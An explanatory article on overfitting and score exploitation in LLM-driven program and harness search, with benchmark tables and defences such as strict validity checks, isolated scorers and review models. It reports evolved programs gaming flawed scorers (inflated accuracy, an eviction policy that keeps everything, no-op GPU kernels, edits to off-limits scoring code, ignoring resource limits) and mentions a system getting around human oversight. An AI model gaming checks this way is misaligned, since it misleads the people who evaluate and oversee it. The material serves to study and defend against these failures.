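To score a program, they hid 20% of a network's links and measured how often the program ranked a hidden link above a pair of nodes with no link. This number is called the AUC, and guessing gives 0.5. The table compares the two evolved programs with the two strongest of the study's four human-designed methods. The stacked model combines 42 measurements of the network, and the block model sorts nodes into groups and estimates how likely the groups are to connect.

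| Method | 8 synthetic set-ups | 550 real networks | 30 larger real networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block model | 0.746 | 0.765 | 0.851 |
| Stacked model | 0.634 | 0.778 | 0.869 |
| Evolved with Qwen | 0.803 | 0.877 | 0.940 |
| Evolved with Gemini | 0.755 | 0.913 | 0.951 |

None of the 580 real networks was in the search set. The search set had counterparts for the social and transport networks, but not for the biological, economic and technological ones, so the averages mix familiar families with new ones. The synthetic set-ups are closer to a test on new instances, because the same kind of generator produced part of the search set.

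The Gemini program scored 0.896 on its search networks and 0.913 on the 550 others, so its generalisation gap is negative. This doesn't mean that it works better on unfamiliar networks, since Vlaskin and Altmann picked the four real search networks partly because existing methods did poorly on them. Its lead of 0.135 over the stacked model matters more than the gap.

Ten networks were probably enough because the evolved programs adapt to each network they are given. To guess links, each program computes a list of measurements for every pair of nodes, then trains a classifier on the network's visible links. The search fixed the measurements and the training procedure, but the program learns how much each measurement counts afresh for each network, whether it is a power grid or a food web.

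The advantage isn't universal, though. On one power grid in the larger set, the block model scored 0.85 and the Gemini program 0.83.

### A regularity that the held-out networks shared

On the same power grid, the Qwen program scored 0.98. It also outscored the Gemini program on a map of European roads, 0.93 to 0.79. The likely reason is that the Qwen program's 40 measurements include the difference between two nodes' identification numbers.

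These numbers are supposed to be arbitrary. In practice, people who compile datasets tend to number neighbouring things consecutively, so nodes with close numbers are more likely to be linked. The synthetic networks used in the search had this property too, which is why the search found it. When Vlaskin and Altmann shuffled the numbers, the Qwen program's score on the 550 networks dropped noticeably, while the Gemini program's score stayed the same.

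The Qwen program passed a test on 580 unseen networks while relying on how the nodes were numbered, which has nothing to do with how networks form links. The held-out networks could not have revealed this, because they came from people with the same numbering habits. Revealing it took a deliberate change to the numbering and a new measurement. Whether to call the result overfitting depends on the use. The numbering helps if the next network is also numbered meaningfully, but it is useless if a database assigns the numbers at random.

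### A different task

Zelikman and colleagues took one of their better improvers after four rounds of self-improvement on the noisy bit-string puzzle and tested it, unchanged, on five other tasks.

| Task | Starting solution | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT (make a logical formula true) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Bit-string puzzle without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
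| Max-cut (split a network in two, cutting many links) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment (place facilities at sites) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The improved improver won on all five tasks. The puzzle without noise is an easier version of the original puzzle, so the other four are better evidence. A new task also changes the code being improved much more than it changes the improver's job, which is always to ask a language model for better code, test the answers and keep the good ones. The improved version keeps its three best solutions and alternates between bold and cautious requests, and neither method is specific to strings of bits.

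The gain on quadratic assignment may be small because the improver's strategy suited that task badly, or because no improver could have done much better with GPT-4 and the same limits. One could tell these apart by evolving another improver on quadratic assignment itself and comparing the two.

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. Its search rewrote the whole harness, which is the program around a language model that supplies its instructions, tools and working procedure. There were two benchmarks: SecRepoBench, where the model fills in a missing piece of code in an existing C or C++ project, and BaxBench, where it writes a complete web application. In both, the code has to pass functional tests and withstand a real attack.

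| Harness | Success on BaxBench | Success on SecRepoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 42.9% | 46.7% |
| Meta-Harness, evolved on the other benchmark | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Harmony Harness, evolved on the other benchmark | 57.1% | 70.0% |
| Harmony Harness, evolved on the same benchmark | 67.9% | 76.7% |

Meta-Harness is an earlier system that rewrites the harness as a single block. Harnesses it evolved on one of the two benchmarks, BaxBench and SecRepoBench, did worse on the other than the unevolved harness. Each set has about 30 tasks, so the loss is only one task on BaxBench and three on SecRepoBench, but at the very least the search produced no gains that carried over.

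Harmony Harness stores general parts separately from parts written for one benchmark, and transfers only the general ones to the target benchmark. This gave well over half of the gain from evolving on the target itself. The true share is probably higher, because the figures in the last row come from the tasks that guided the search and so include some overfitting.

A more varied search set should also help, and Goldie and colleagues tested this. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 revise a DeepSeek-V3.2 research agent's instructions 30 times, using either the same task every time or up to 30 different ones. They then ran the agents on DiscoBench.

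| Tasks used for tuning | Meta-train rating, familiar areas | Meta-test rating, familiar areas | Meta-test rating, new areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

Instructions tuned on more tasks scored higher in both meta-test columns. In areas of machine learning that the tuning had covered, instructions tuned on 30 tasks would be expected to beat those tuned on one task 64% of the time. In new areas the figure is 56%, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the benefit there is plausible but not established. Instructions tuned on few tasks focused on the details of those tasks, while those tuned on 30 gave broader advice about research.

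The meta-train column has no such pattern. Picking the instructions with the highest meta-train rating would have led to the five-task version, which came third of four on the meta-test datasets in the same areas.

### FunSearch's bin-packing rules

FunSearch's rules for online bin packing have had a narrow test and a wide one, with very different results. Romera-Paredes and colleagues beat the best-fit heuristic on four benchmark sets from the OR-Library. For the search, they used 20 random instances modelled on the smallest of those sets.

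Those four sets have 20 instances each and differ only in the number of items, whose sizes always come from the same uniform distribution. A second rule was for item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a lopsided curve like those found in many real scheduling problems. Its three test sets had five instances each and also differed only in the number of items. So the original experiments tested FunSearch on new instances, including longer sequences, from the same distributions, and it passed.

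In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) compared five rules designed by people with five written by language models on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. They left out the OR-Library sets that matched the problems used in the search. Three of the language-model rules came from FunSearch, and two came from the team behind a later system called Evolution of Heuristics (EoH). They measured the percentage of bins each rule used above a theoretical minimum. For the overall ranking, they added up each rule's 12 dataset averages, so a dataset of 10 instances counted as much as one of 3,840.

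Best fit came first overall, and was best or equal best on 10 of the 12 datasets. The FunSearch rule from the original OR-Library tests came second. Another FunSearch rule from the same search instances came eighth, though it alone had the best result on one dataset. FunSearch's Weibull rule was the worst of the ten on every dataset, including one whose item sizes follow a Weibull distribution with different settings. It matched the best result on only one of the 6,064 instances.

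The second-placed rule's code helps explain both its success and its limits. The rule scores each bin by the space left after adding the item. A gap of up to 3 units scores 3 or 4, a gap of 8 or 9 units scores 0.9, and a gap well above 20 scores 0.99. Suppose a 50-unit item could go into a bin with 58 units free or a bin with 80. Best fit would choose the first bin and leave 8 units free, while FunSearch's rule would choose the second and leave 30.

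That is a good choice if no item is smaller than 20 units, because nothing will ever fit into the 8 units but something may still fit into the 30. If small items are common, the reason for the rule disappears. The advantage comes from a fact about the item sizes in the search set, and the rule encodes that fact only as a list of thresholds.

The thresholds are also absolute numbers. In one of Sim and colleagues' datasets a bin holds 100,000 units, so almost every gap is far above 20 and almost every bin scores 0.99. If ties go to the earliest bin, as they do in the standard numerical library, the rule becomes "first fit", a decades-old method that puts each item into the earliest bin with room. First fit performs reasonably well on almost all distributions. This may be a good part of why the rule ranked second, since it often becomes first fit outside the distribution used in its search.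 The Weibull rule doesn't reduce to anything as sensible. It adds up powers of the free space divided by powers of the item size, then subtracts each bin's score from that of the next bin in the list.

The eighth-placed rule was slightly better than the second-placed one on the benchmark set that the search instances imitated, and fell behind only on the three sets with more items. The search score therefore could not have distinguished the rule that generalized well from the one that generalized poorly, and someone choosing by that score alone might well have published the wrong rule.

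Rankings from small test sets can also reverse in larger tests. The EoH researchers found that their main rule beat a simpler variant on five Weibull instances per setting. In the larger comparison, the simpler variant ranked fourth overall, above the main rule, and first of the ten rules on the Weibull dataset.

These results are consistent with the FunSearch paper, which claimed an improvement on particular well-studied distributions, but they contradict the looser claim that FunSearch found a better bin-packing algorithm than best fit. A specialist rule can still be useful to a warehouse that receives similar parcels every day and doesn't need to handle datasets with bins of 100,000 units. Sim and colleagues object to paying $800 to $1,400, their figure for one FunSearch experiment, for a rule that may stop working when the parcels change. Judging by Vlaskin and Altmann's $52.50, the price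 has fallen a good deal since then, but the warehouse would still need to notice when its parcels have changed.

### Programs with the search set written into them

Some programs go beyond a convenient threshold and contain facts about the search problems. Yu and colleagues found several when they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), an earlier system in which a coding agent rewrites its own code, on SecRepoBench. One evolved harness treated every security flaw as a program reading past the end of its memory while decoding UTF-8 text, and handled every repair accordingly. Another contained a prewritten series of fixes for programs that write past the end of memory. A third treated the flaw as a program reserving slightly too little space for one type of text.

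Each assumption was right often enough on the 30 search tasks for DGM to keep the harness. Yu and colleagues also had 30 new tasks with crash types that occurred in the search set and 30 with crash types that did not. The table gives the change in the percentage of attacks blocked, compared with the harness before evolution.

| System | Search tasks | New tasks, familiar crash types | New tasks, unfamiliar crash types |
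|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +16.6 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| DGM | +20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmony Harness | +36.6 | +26.6 | +20.0 |

DGM lost its entire gain even on the familiar crash types, the easier part of the test. Its assumptions must therefore have been specific to individual search tasks, not just to types of crash. Some of the 20 points presumably also came from selection bias, since the final harness was chosen for its search score and one task is worth 3.3 points. Harmony Harness includes a step that looks for task-specific hard-coded details and replaces them with general ones, and Yu and colleagues did not find the same pattern in its programs.

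This could be called either overfitting or cheating. The score was correct in these cases, since the repaired code did pass the tests and the attacks. But the task is to find the flaw, and a harness that already contains the diagnosis doesn't do that. At the extreme, a program could recognise each search task by its name and return a stored answer. Its score would be accurate for those tasks but would give no information about its performance on others.

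For testing, hard-coded facts belong with overfitting. The outputs are valid, so a better validity check would not remove the advantage, but a new set of problems would. For judging the result, a table of stored answers is closer to cheating, especially if the instructions asked for a general method. There is no sharp line between overfitting and cheating. The image dimensions in DiscoBench programs look like carelessness and the thresholds in FunSearch's rule look like legitimate specialisation, but both are facts about the search set written as constants.

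A mention of the benchmark in the code is a poor guide to which constants matter. Yu and colleagues give the example of a tool that compiles the code and launches a trial attack. Its commands are specific to one benchmark, but the idea of testing a repair before submitting it would help anywhere. They propose to settle doubtful cases by experiment. Take a harness C, make a copy C⁺ that differs only by the suspicious piece of code, and calculate

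Δ_gap = [s_search(C⁺) − s_search(C)] − [s_held-out(C⁺) − s_held-out(C)],

where s is the success rate. If the piece helps on the search tasks and does nothing elsewhere, Δ_gap is large. If it helps equally everywhere, Δ_gap is about zero. This is the comparison with a baseline from the start of the section, applied to a single edit, and it identifies which part of a program has overfitted instead of only showing that some part has.

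### When one instance is the whole problem

None of these objections applies to a search for a single mathematical object. FunSearch built its record cap set in eight dimensions with a program that gives each of the 6,561 possible vectors a priority. A fixed routine then goes through the vectors from highest to lowest priority and adds each one that keeps the set a valid cap set. The claim that the resulting 512 vectors form a valid cap set would be true even if the priority function relied on peculiarities of dimension 8 and failed completely in dimension 9.

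Generalisation matters again when someone makes a claim about the program or the idea behind it. FunSearch also searched for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. One program it found, for vectors with 12 coordinates, raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the code and noticed that it seemed to treat the 12 coordinates as four interchangeable groups of three. They confirmed that the set had this symmetry, and by focusing on symmetric sets they were able to construct much larger ones.

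The program fitted one instance, but people found a pattern in it that held for others. They didn't need held-out problems for that either, because a computer can check each new set exactly. For a formula meant to hold at every size, such as the one for Kakeya sets, a good score at many sizes is a reason to look for a proof but doesn't prove the formula.

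## Programs that exploit errors in the scoring code

In score exploitation, a program gets a high score through an error or omission in the score function, without doing the intended task. Many papers call this "reward hacking". It differs from overfitting because the score is wrong even on the problems used in the search. An overfitted program's score is accurate on those problems, but the program does worse on others.

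Researchers can test whether a program exploits an error in the scoring code by correcting the error and scoring the same program on the same problems again. If the gain disappears, the program was exploiting the error. Testing on new problems alone may not reveal this, because a score function that doesn't check a rule on the old problems won't check it on the new ones either.

Let Δ_u(S) be a program's gain over the baseline on a set of problems S under the score function u, and let u* be the corrected score function. Leaving noise aside, the gain on the search set splits into three parts:

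Δ_u(search) = [Δ_u(search) − Δ_u*(search)] + [Δ_u*(search) − Δ_u*(held-out)] + Δ_u*(held-out).

The first bracket is exploitation, the second is overfitting, and the last term is the gain that carries over to new problems. Some researchers define exploitation more broadly. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which analyses thousands of runs, counts any program that improves an easily computed score without improving the true objective, so its definition covers both brackets.

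The corrected function u* also depends on what people wanted, which they may never have written down. NIST, the US standards institute, says scoring functions "must capture the evaluator's intent". That intent is debatable for some of the GPU programs below.

### An accuracy of over 1000%

In STOP's bit-string puzzle, a program had to predict the labels of test strings. The score function divided the number of correct predictions by the number of strings, but it did not check the shape of the prediction array. When a program returned an array with unexpected dimensions, Zelikman and colleagues got an accuracy score of over 1000% instead of an error message.

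Broadcasting, a feature of numerical libraries, can produce an accuracy above 100%. If the predictions arrive as a column and the labels as a row, the library compares every prediction with every label. With 30 strings, that makes 900 comparisons, and about half of them match by chance. Dividing those 450 matches by the 30 strings gives a score of 15, or 1500%. The program doesn't have to predict well, and a new set of strings would give about the same score. Checking that the predictions are a plain list of 30 entries removes the whole gain.

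### A compression method that compressed nothing

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for programs that reduce a language model's memory use. A language model stores intermediate results for every token of its prompt in a KV cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself when the prompt is long. An eviction policy decides which tokens to drop from the cache. Each candidate policy had to rate the tokens and return a list of those to keep. Its score was the language model's result on RULER, a set of 13 tasks such as finding planted facts in a long text.

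Two searches produced policies that scored 95.6 when they were supposed to discard 88% of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with its whole cache, and an established method called ChunkKV scored 69.2. Poudel and colleagues found the policies' scores suspiciously high, checked which tokens they kept, and found that they kept all of them.

The original code rearranged the list so that the k best tokens came last, then cut off everything before them. The language model's edit removed this cut, so the whole cache remained. The score function measured the quality of the answers but did not count the tokens kept. Asking more questions could not have exposed the error, because a model with its whole cache answers new questions just as well.

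When Poudel and colleagues restored the cut, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. Both had led ChunkKV by 26.4 points, but now the first trailed it by 1.0 and the second by 42.2. If the search kept editing the second policy after the cut disappeared, that would explain its low score. While a policy keeps every token, its ratings don't affect the score, so selection can't improve them.

The same error recurred in a longer search of 1,500 iterations, which took about three weeks. At iteration 1073, the best policy scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the team's best policy, while discarding 83% of the cache. It used the same three measurements of attention as the team's policy, although the search had started from different ones. At iteration 1264, a program that again kept the whole cache became the highest scorer, with 95.6. This time, the step that should have discarded tokens was missing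 from a function that the file marked as off limits. OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention the markers, and the system did not reject edits to off-limits code. Counting the tokens would have stopped this program too, so the long search presumably ran without that check.

Poudel and colleagues discarded the result from iteration 1264 and reported the program from iteration 1073 instead. That was the right correction, but it leaves weaker evidence that evolution can find such policies when it starts far from them. Their main result is now an intermediate program from a single search, and the two planned repeats stalled before saving anything. Poudel and colleagues acknowledge that the result could have been luck.

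### GPU programs that were too fast

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) describes Sakana AI's system for evolving kernels that give the same output as a PyTorch operation in less time. The score function compared the two outputs and measured the speed. Across the 250 KernelBench tasks, the median speed-up was 1.34 times. On the project's web page, Lange and colleagues advertised speed-ups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another.

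A Twitter user called @main_horse tested the kernels and helped show that an error in how the evaluation code handled memory had let some of them bypass the correctness check. Sakana AI fixed the code and added an account of the problem to its report, writing that the error affected "a small percentage of cases". In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company wrote "a number of cases". The team also reports checking its top kernels on a range of inputs, so that check either missed the problem or came too late.

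Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common exploit in which the kernel does nothing and the evaluation code reads the output from reused memory, which may still hold the correct answer from the PyTorch run. Random inputs don't prevent this, because PyTorch computes the correct answer for those too and leaves it in the same place. Clearing the memory before the kernel runs helps.

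Sakana AI followed up with a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they removed the nearly 90 tasks they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49 times.

Two of their examples show the range of tasks that the word "flawed" covers. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The PyTorch baseline does a full matrix multiplication, but scaling each row by one number gives the same answer, and a kernel that did this ran 51 times faster. The other task includes a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. Each list in this task has only one entry, so the softmax always gives 1,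 and the two steps after it, a tanh and multiplication by a fixed factor, always produce the same constant. A kernel that wrote this constant into its output and skipped the slow calculation before the softmax ran 124 times faster.

Both kernels give the correct output for every possible input, although Lange and colleagues describe them as "cheating". The first does the intended job well, and its speed-up is misleading only because the baseline is slow. The second is closer to an exploit, because it only writes down a constant, which isn't useful to do faster, and correcting it means changing the task. More than two-thirds of the removed tasks failed only a language model's test for an inefficient baseline, so the fall from 3.13 to 1.49 doesn't show how much of the gain came from exploits.

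### Gaps between the points a verifier checks

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their AlphaEvolve experiments on mathematics, with at least two sources. Some score functions checked only finitely many points for a condition that had to hold at infinitely many. Others used a cheap language model as a judge, and its judgements were unreliable.

Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the score function checks it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. The function

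f(x) = −sin²(1000πx)

is zero at each of those 1,001 points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. A search wouldn't have to produce anything this blatant. If dipping slightly below zero improves the score, selection will favour functions that dip where the verifier doesn't look. Doubling the number of points catches this f but not −sin²(2000πx).

Exploits like these also occur outside program search. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts from AI researchers of surprising behaviour, 16 of them newly documented. In one, agents playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game that made it look as if they had succeeded. In another, a system got around human oversight of a physical manipulation task. Dharna and colleagues chose their cases for being surprising, so the collection is good evidence that many kinds of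 optimisation produce exploits, but little evidence of how often they do.

### How an exploit takes over a search

A deleted cut is an ordinary programming slip. If one edit in a thousand contained it, the chance of it appearing at least once in 1,500 edits would be

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ = 78%.

Once is enough, because the high score makes the program a parent.

A program that exploits a scoring error could spread quickly in Vesper, a search system built around coding agents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) uses five islands, or separate populations, of up to five programs each. Vesper takes 70% of its parents from the top fifth of an island's programs by score, which on a full island is a single program. An exploit with an unbeatable score would therefore be the parent of about 70% of the new candidates on its island.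 After every 50 candidates, Vesper copies top programs to the neighbouring islands. The islands form a ring, so two rounds of copying could take the exploit to all five.

The descendants of a program that exploits a scoring error tend to keep the exploit because any edit that removes it lowers the score. They also displace legitimate programs. A real eviction policy that discards 83% of the cache can hardly outscore one that discards nothing, which is how the cache search lost its policy from iteration 1073. Zelikman and colleagues saw a milder form of this in STOP. When they did not strictly enforce resource limits, most programs followed them at first, but the search selected the ones that ignored them because those scored better.

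### Checking every rule of the output

The easiest defence is to list every rule the output must obey and test each one in the validity check. For the eviction policies, the repaired check requires exactly k tokens, all different and all within the prompt. A program that breaks a rule is invalid and gets no score. This is safer than a penalty, which a large enough gain could outweigh.

The scoring rules have to work for every legitimate kind of program. ChunkKV, for example, keeps or drops whole blocks of 20 tokens. With a 4,096-token prompt and a 12% budget, a policy may keep 491 tokens, but the closest ChunkKV can get is 480 or 500. Poudel and colleagues therefore let block-based policies deviate from the exact number. Each such exception needs its own limit, or it becomes another gap in the scoring code that programs can exploit.

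A score function that rejects correct programs can also lead to exploits. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for exploits in programming tasks, includes nine problems whose test cases contradict the problem statement or accept only one of several valid answers. One kind of test expects a 0 where the statement requires positive integers. Coding agents exploited the tests much more often on these problems than on the others. A program that follows the problem statement can't easily pass such a test, so almost any program that passes is an exploit. Running a few known correct solutions through the score function before the search would reveal the problem.

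It also helps to work out which scores are impossible. Circles that don't overlap in a square of area 1 have a total area of at most 1, so Σrᵢ² ≤ 1/π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of 26 radii is then at most

√(26/π) = 2.877.

Some of Vesper's programs reported impossible scores above 10¹⁰. Physical limits can similarly expose false timings for GPU kernels. Adding two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of ordinary 4-byte numbers moves about 200 million bytes through memory, which takes roughly 60 microseconds on an Nvidia H100. A reported time of 5 microseconds must be an error, even if the kernel passes the correctness check. These limits catch only gross exploits, so a false packing score of 2.64 would pass and look like a new record.

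### Exact arithmetic

Exact arithmetic removes the tolerance that small exploits depend on. If a packing's coordinates and radii are fractions, the computer can check

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²

without rounding anything, because squaring both sides gets rid of the square root. A packing that passed with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ is easy to repair. Shrinking every radius by 10⁻⁹ removes the overlaps and costs only 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ of the score.

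Vesper's best packings would benefit from this check. Ishibashi and colleagues report 2.63599, while Packomania's record is 2.635983. The difference may be a tiny real improvement or the result of rounding. It could also come from the tolerance, since allowing overlaps of one millionth would be enough to produce it.

Exact arithmetic at individual points does nothing about the gaps between them. For those, the verifier needs a limit on how fast the function can change. If its slope is never steeper than M and the points are a distance h apart, every x is within h/2 of a checked point, so

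f(x) ≥ m − Mh/2,

where m is the smallest value at the checked points. For −sin²(1000πx), M is about 3,142 and h is 0.001, so the verifier can guarantee only that f is above −1.57, and it should reject the function. This is slower than a simple check and requires a reliable value for M, which the verifier has to work out itself instead of accepting it from the candidate. For some problems, a formal proof can replace the numerical check altogether.

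### Random hidden inputs

Testing on new random inputs catches programs that give correct answers only on the original test cases. If a program is wrong on a fraction q of all inputs, the chance that n random inputs miss every error is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, that chance is 37% with 100 inputs and 0.7% with 500. For this reason, robust-kbench tests each kernel with several starting states and input sizes, while KernelBench tests only one input size per task.

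But most of the exploits described above would still pass the tests with any number of random inputs. The right answer is already in memory each time the kernel that does nothing runs, the softmax is always 1, and the eviction policy keeps everything whatever the prompt. Random inputs are good at catching memorised answers but not at catching programs that exploit a missing rule. They also tend to miss errors in rare special cases, such as an empty list or two equal numbers, so the tests should include those deliberately.

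### A scorer that the candidate cannot alter

Marking the editable region and giving the model instructions are not enough to protect the scoring code. In STOP's tests, fewer than 1% of proposed programs disabled a safeguard, but a written warning did not lower the rate. Poudel and colleagues propose a change of about ten lines to OpenEvolve that would reject any edit outside the editable region. The risk is greater with coding agents, which can open and change files. Vesper's starting repository, for example, contains both the algorithm and the evaluation code, and its agents have unrestricted access to the files in their workspace.

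A safer design copies only the editable part of a candidate into a clean set of files, as DiscoBench does, and runs it in a separate process from the scorer. The scorer then receives plain data from the candidate, such as a list of coordinates, and checks it with code and memory the candidate can't reach. Speed tests are harder to separate this way because the scorer has to time the candidate while it runs.

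Keeping the scorer separate from the programs it tests protects its existing rules, but some necessary rules may still be missing. In the first cache searches, the programs didn't change the scorer but returned a list that it had no rule for counting.

### Review by a second model

In Vesper, a second agent reads the code of each scored candidate. It decides whether the program solves the problem or exploits the scoring, and programs it flags can't become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on the 26-circle problem with two OpenAI models. They ran every version twice with a budget of 40 million tokens, and the reviewing agent always used GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, the cheaper of the two. In some versions, the searching agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts.

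| Searching model | Database | Best score without review | Best score with review | Candidates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 2.63599 | 2.63110 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 2.63586 | 2.62721 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 2.63598 | 2.61232 | 0% |

Ishibashi and colleagues afterwards removed any score above 3 from the runs without review. They write that review improved the stronger model's results, but there is no improvement in these scores. Review also uses tokens that could otherwise go to producing candidates. Without the database, the stronger model produced an average of 338 candidates with review and 452 without. The cheaper model did worse with review but produced only slightly fewer candidates, so chance may explain much of that difference.

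The stronger model could still find the best packing without review, even with impossible scores in its population. This suggests that exploits did less damage here than one would expect from the parent-selection rule. But each version was run only twice, and many methods reach the same limit on this problem, so the result is weak evidence about harder searches.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the difference between them looks real. Without review, the stronger model's scores went above 10¹⁰, while the cheaper model's never exceeded 2.636.

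The paper does not report how often the reviewer was wrong, but its figures allow a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. The reviewer flagged none of about 376 programs by the cheaper model. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, its false-alarm rate on such programs is probably below 1%. The rate could be higher on the stronger model's more elaborate code. The rate of missed exploits is unknown. No impossible score survived the review, but a simple rule rejecting scores above 2.877 would have had the same result. Measuring the miss rate would require planting known exploits, including subtle ones, among legitimate programs and counting how many the reviewer finds.

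Lange and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reviewers for GPU kernels, but these reviewers looked for ordinary mistakes rather than exploits. Three specialised reviewers were right 82% of the time about compilation, 80% about memory access and 73% about numerical correctness. Each figure comes from 30 kernels, half of them faulty, so guessing would score 50%. In one set of tests, filtering with these reviewers raised the share of working kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%.

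That accuracy is useful for saving GPU time but would be poor for detecting exploits. Suppose 80 of 1,000 candidates are exploits and a reviewer is right about 80% of programs of either kind. It catches 64 exploits and misses 16, and it also rejects 184 of the 920 legitimate programs. The 16 it misses may have the highest scores, in which case the search will build on them. A reviewer is best used alongside strict output checks, to look for rules they are missing. When it finds one, the rule should be added to the validity check, which will then catch every later case.

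### Scoring the old candidates again

The main advantage of a fixed score function is that its scores are comparable, and scores from before and after a repair are not. Projects can restore comparability by treating each repair as a new score function and rescoring the baseline and every stored candidate.

The work involved depends on the repair. If it only adds a rule, then

u₂(p) = u₁(p) if p obeys the new rule, and p is invalid otherwise.

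If a repair only adds a check, the scores of programs that pass it don't change, so only the check has to be run on each candidate. For example, counting the tokens an eviction policy keeps takes far less time than running the benchmark. If the repair changes how the score is calculated, as in STOP, every candidate needs a full evaluation. For the 1,500-iteration cache search, that would take about 50 hours, roughly a tenth of the time the search took. Each program would need a first test of about 75 seconds, and the 12% that pass would need a second of about 375 seconds.

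Rescoring only the winner can miss the best program under the new scoring function, since that program may have lost under the old one. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a practical way to handle this with Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest kernel marked as correct and reviewed it for exploits. If it failed, they reviewed the next fastest, until one passed or none were left. They did not rerun the kernels, so any errors in Sakana AI's recorded times remain in the comparison.

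Correcting a candidate is different from rescoring it. The two eviction policies that kept everything have no score under the repaired rules. The scores of 68.2 and 27.0 belong to new programs, which Poudel and colleagues made by restoring the missing cut. These scores help show that the gain was false, but they don't show what the search would have found with a correct score function.

Rescoring also can't supply the candidates that the search never produced. Once an exploit takes over, many of the later programs descend from it, and the search uses less of its compute on legitimate ones. The safest course is to restart from the last saved population that passes the new check. If that takes too much compute, the best program that passes is still a valid result, provided that the researchers say where in the search it came from.

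People usually start looking for errors when a score seems too good. The 1000% accuracy and the perfect compression were easy to notice, but an exploit that adds two points might never be noticed. Inspecting a few programs with ordinary scores as closely as the suspicious ones gives some idea of how many such exploits remain.

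## Checks that do not rely on the score

A repaired score function rules out only the errors somebody has thought of, but some checks do not use the search's scoring code. Anyone who has the coordinates of a packing can verify it exactly. A formal proof can establish facts about an algorithm, including how it behaves on untested inputs. An organisation that uses a program can measure what it saves. Each check supports a different claim, and a program can pass one and fail another.

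### Two packings that round to 2.63598

For the 26 circles, AlphaEvolve reached a sum of radii of 2.63586 and ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598. The difference is only 0.00012, so a slight overlap between ShinkaEvolve's circles could explain it.

Shrinking every radius by the check's tolerance removes any overlaps the check allowed, and lowers the sum of the 26 radii by 26 times the tolerance. ShinkaEvolve's lead of 0.00012 could therefore disappear only if its check had allowed overlaps of more than about 4 millionths of the square's side.

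Tolerance matters much more when comparing the best packings. Until 27 July 2026, the record in Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square* was a symmetric packing with a score of 2.635977394754. An asymmetric packing with a score of 2.635983084918 then replaced it. Both scores round to 2.63598, so the published figure doesn't show which packing ShinkaEvolve found.

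The two records differ by 0.0000057, and a tolerance of one millionth is enough to reverse their order. Adding half a millionth to every radius of the symmetric packing would raise its score by 0.000013, more than twice the difference. Gideoni and colleagues avoid such false rankings by treating two results as equal if they pass the default closeness test in NumPy, a numerical library, which for this problem means they differ by less than about 0.000026. This rule ties the two records but still separates 2.63586 from 2.63598.

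The higher figure would very probably pass a strict test. Packomania's own program found the asymmetric packing, and Haowei Lin had published a record for 26 circles about two weeks earlier. This packing would fall below AlphaEvolve's score only if its overlaps exceeded 4 millionths, which is unlikely in a table that gives 12 decimal places. But Packomania states no tolerance and reports no exact check, and its packing may not be the one that ShinkaEvolve found, so a strict test of ShinkaEvolve's result would need ShinkaEvolve's coordinates.

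A stricter test of the Packomania record is possible because the site publishes the coordinates. The packing has 78 contacts, including those with the edges of the square, which matches the number of unknown coordinates and radii for 26 circles. If the 78 contact equations are independent, they determine the packing, and a computer can calculate its coordinates to any precision. Interval arithmetic can then finish the proof by replacing each number with a guaranteed lower and upper limit, so rounding can't hide an overlap. *Interval methods for verifying structural optimality of circle packing configurations* (2007) describes how interval arithmetic solved the problems of packing 28, 29 and 30 equal circles, with guaranteed limits on the best density and on every packing that achieves it.

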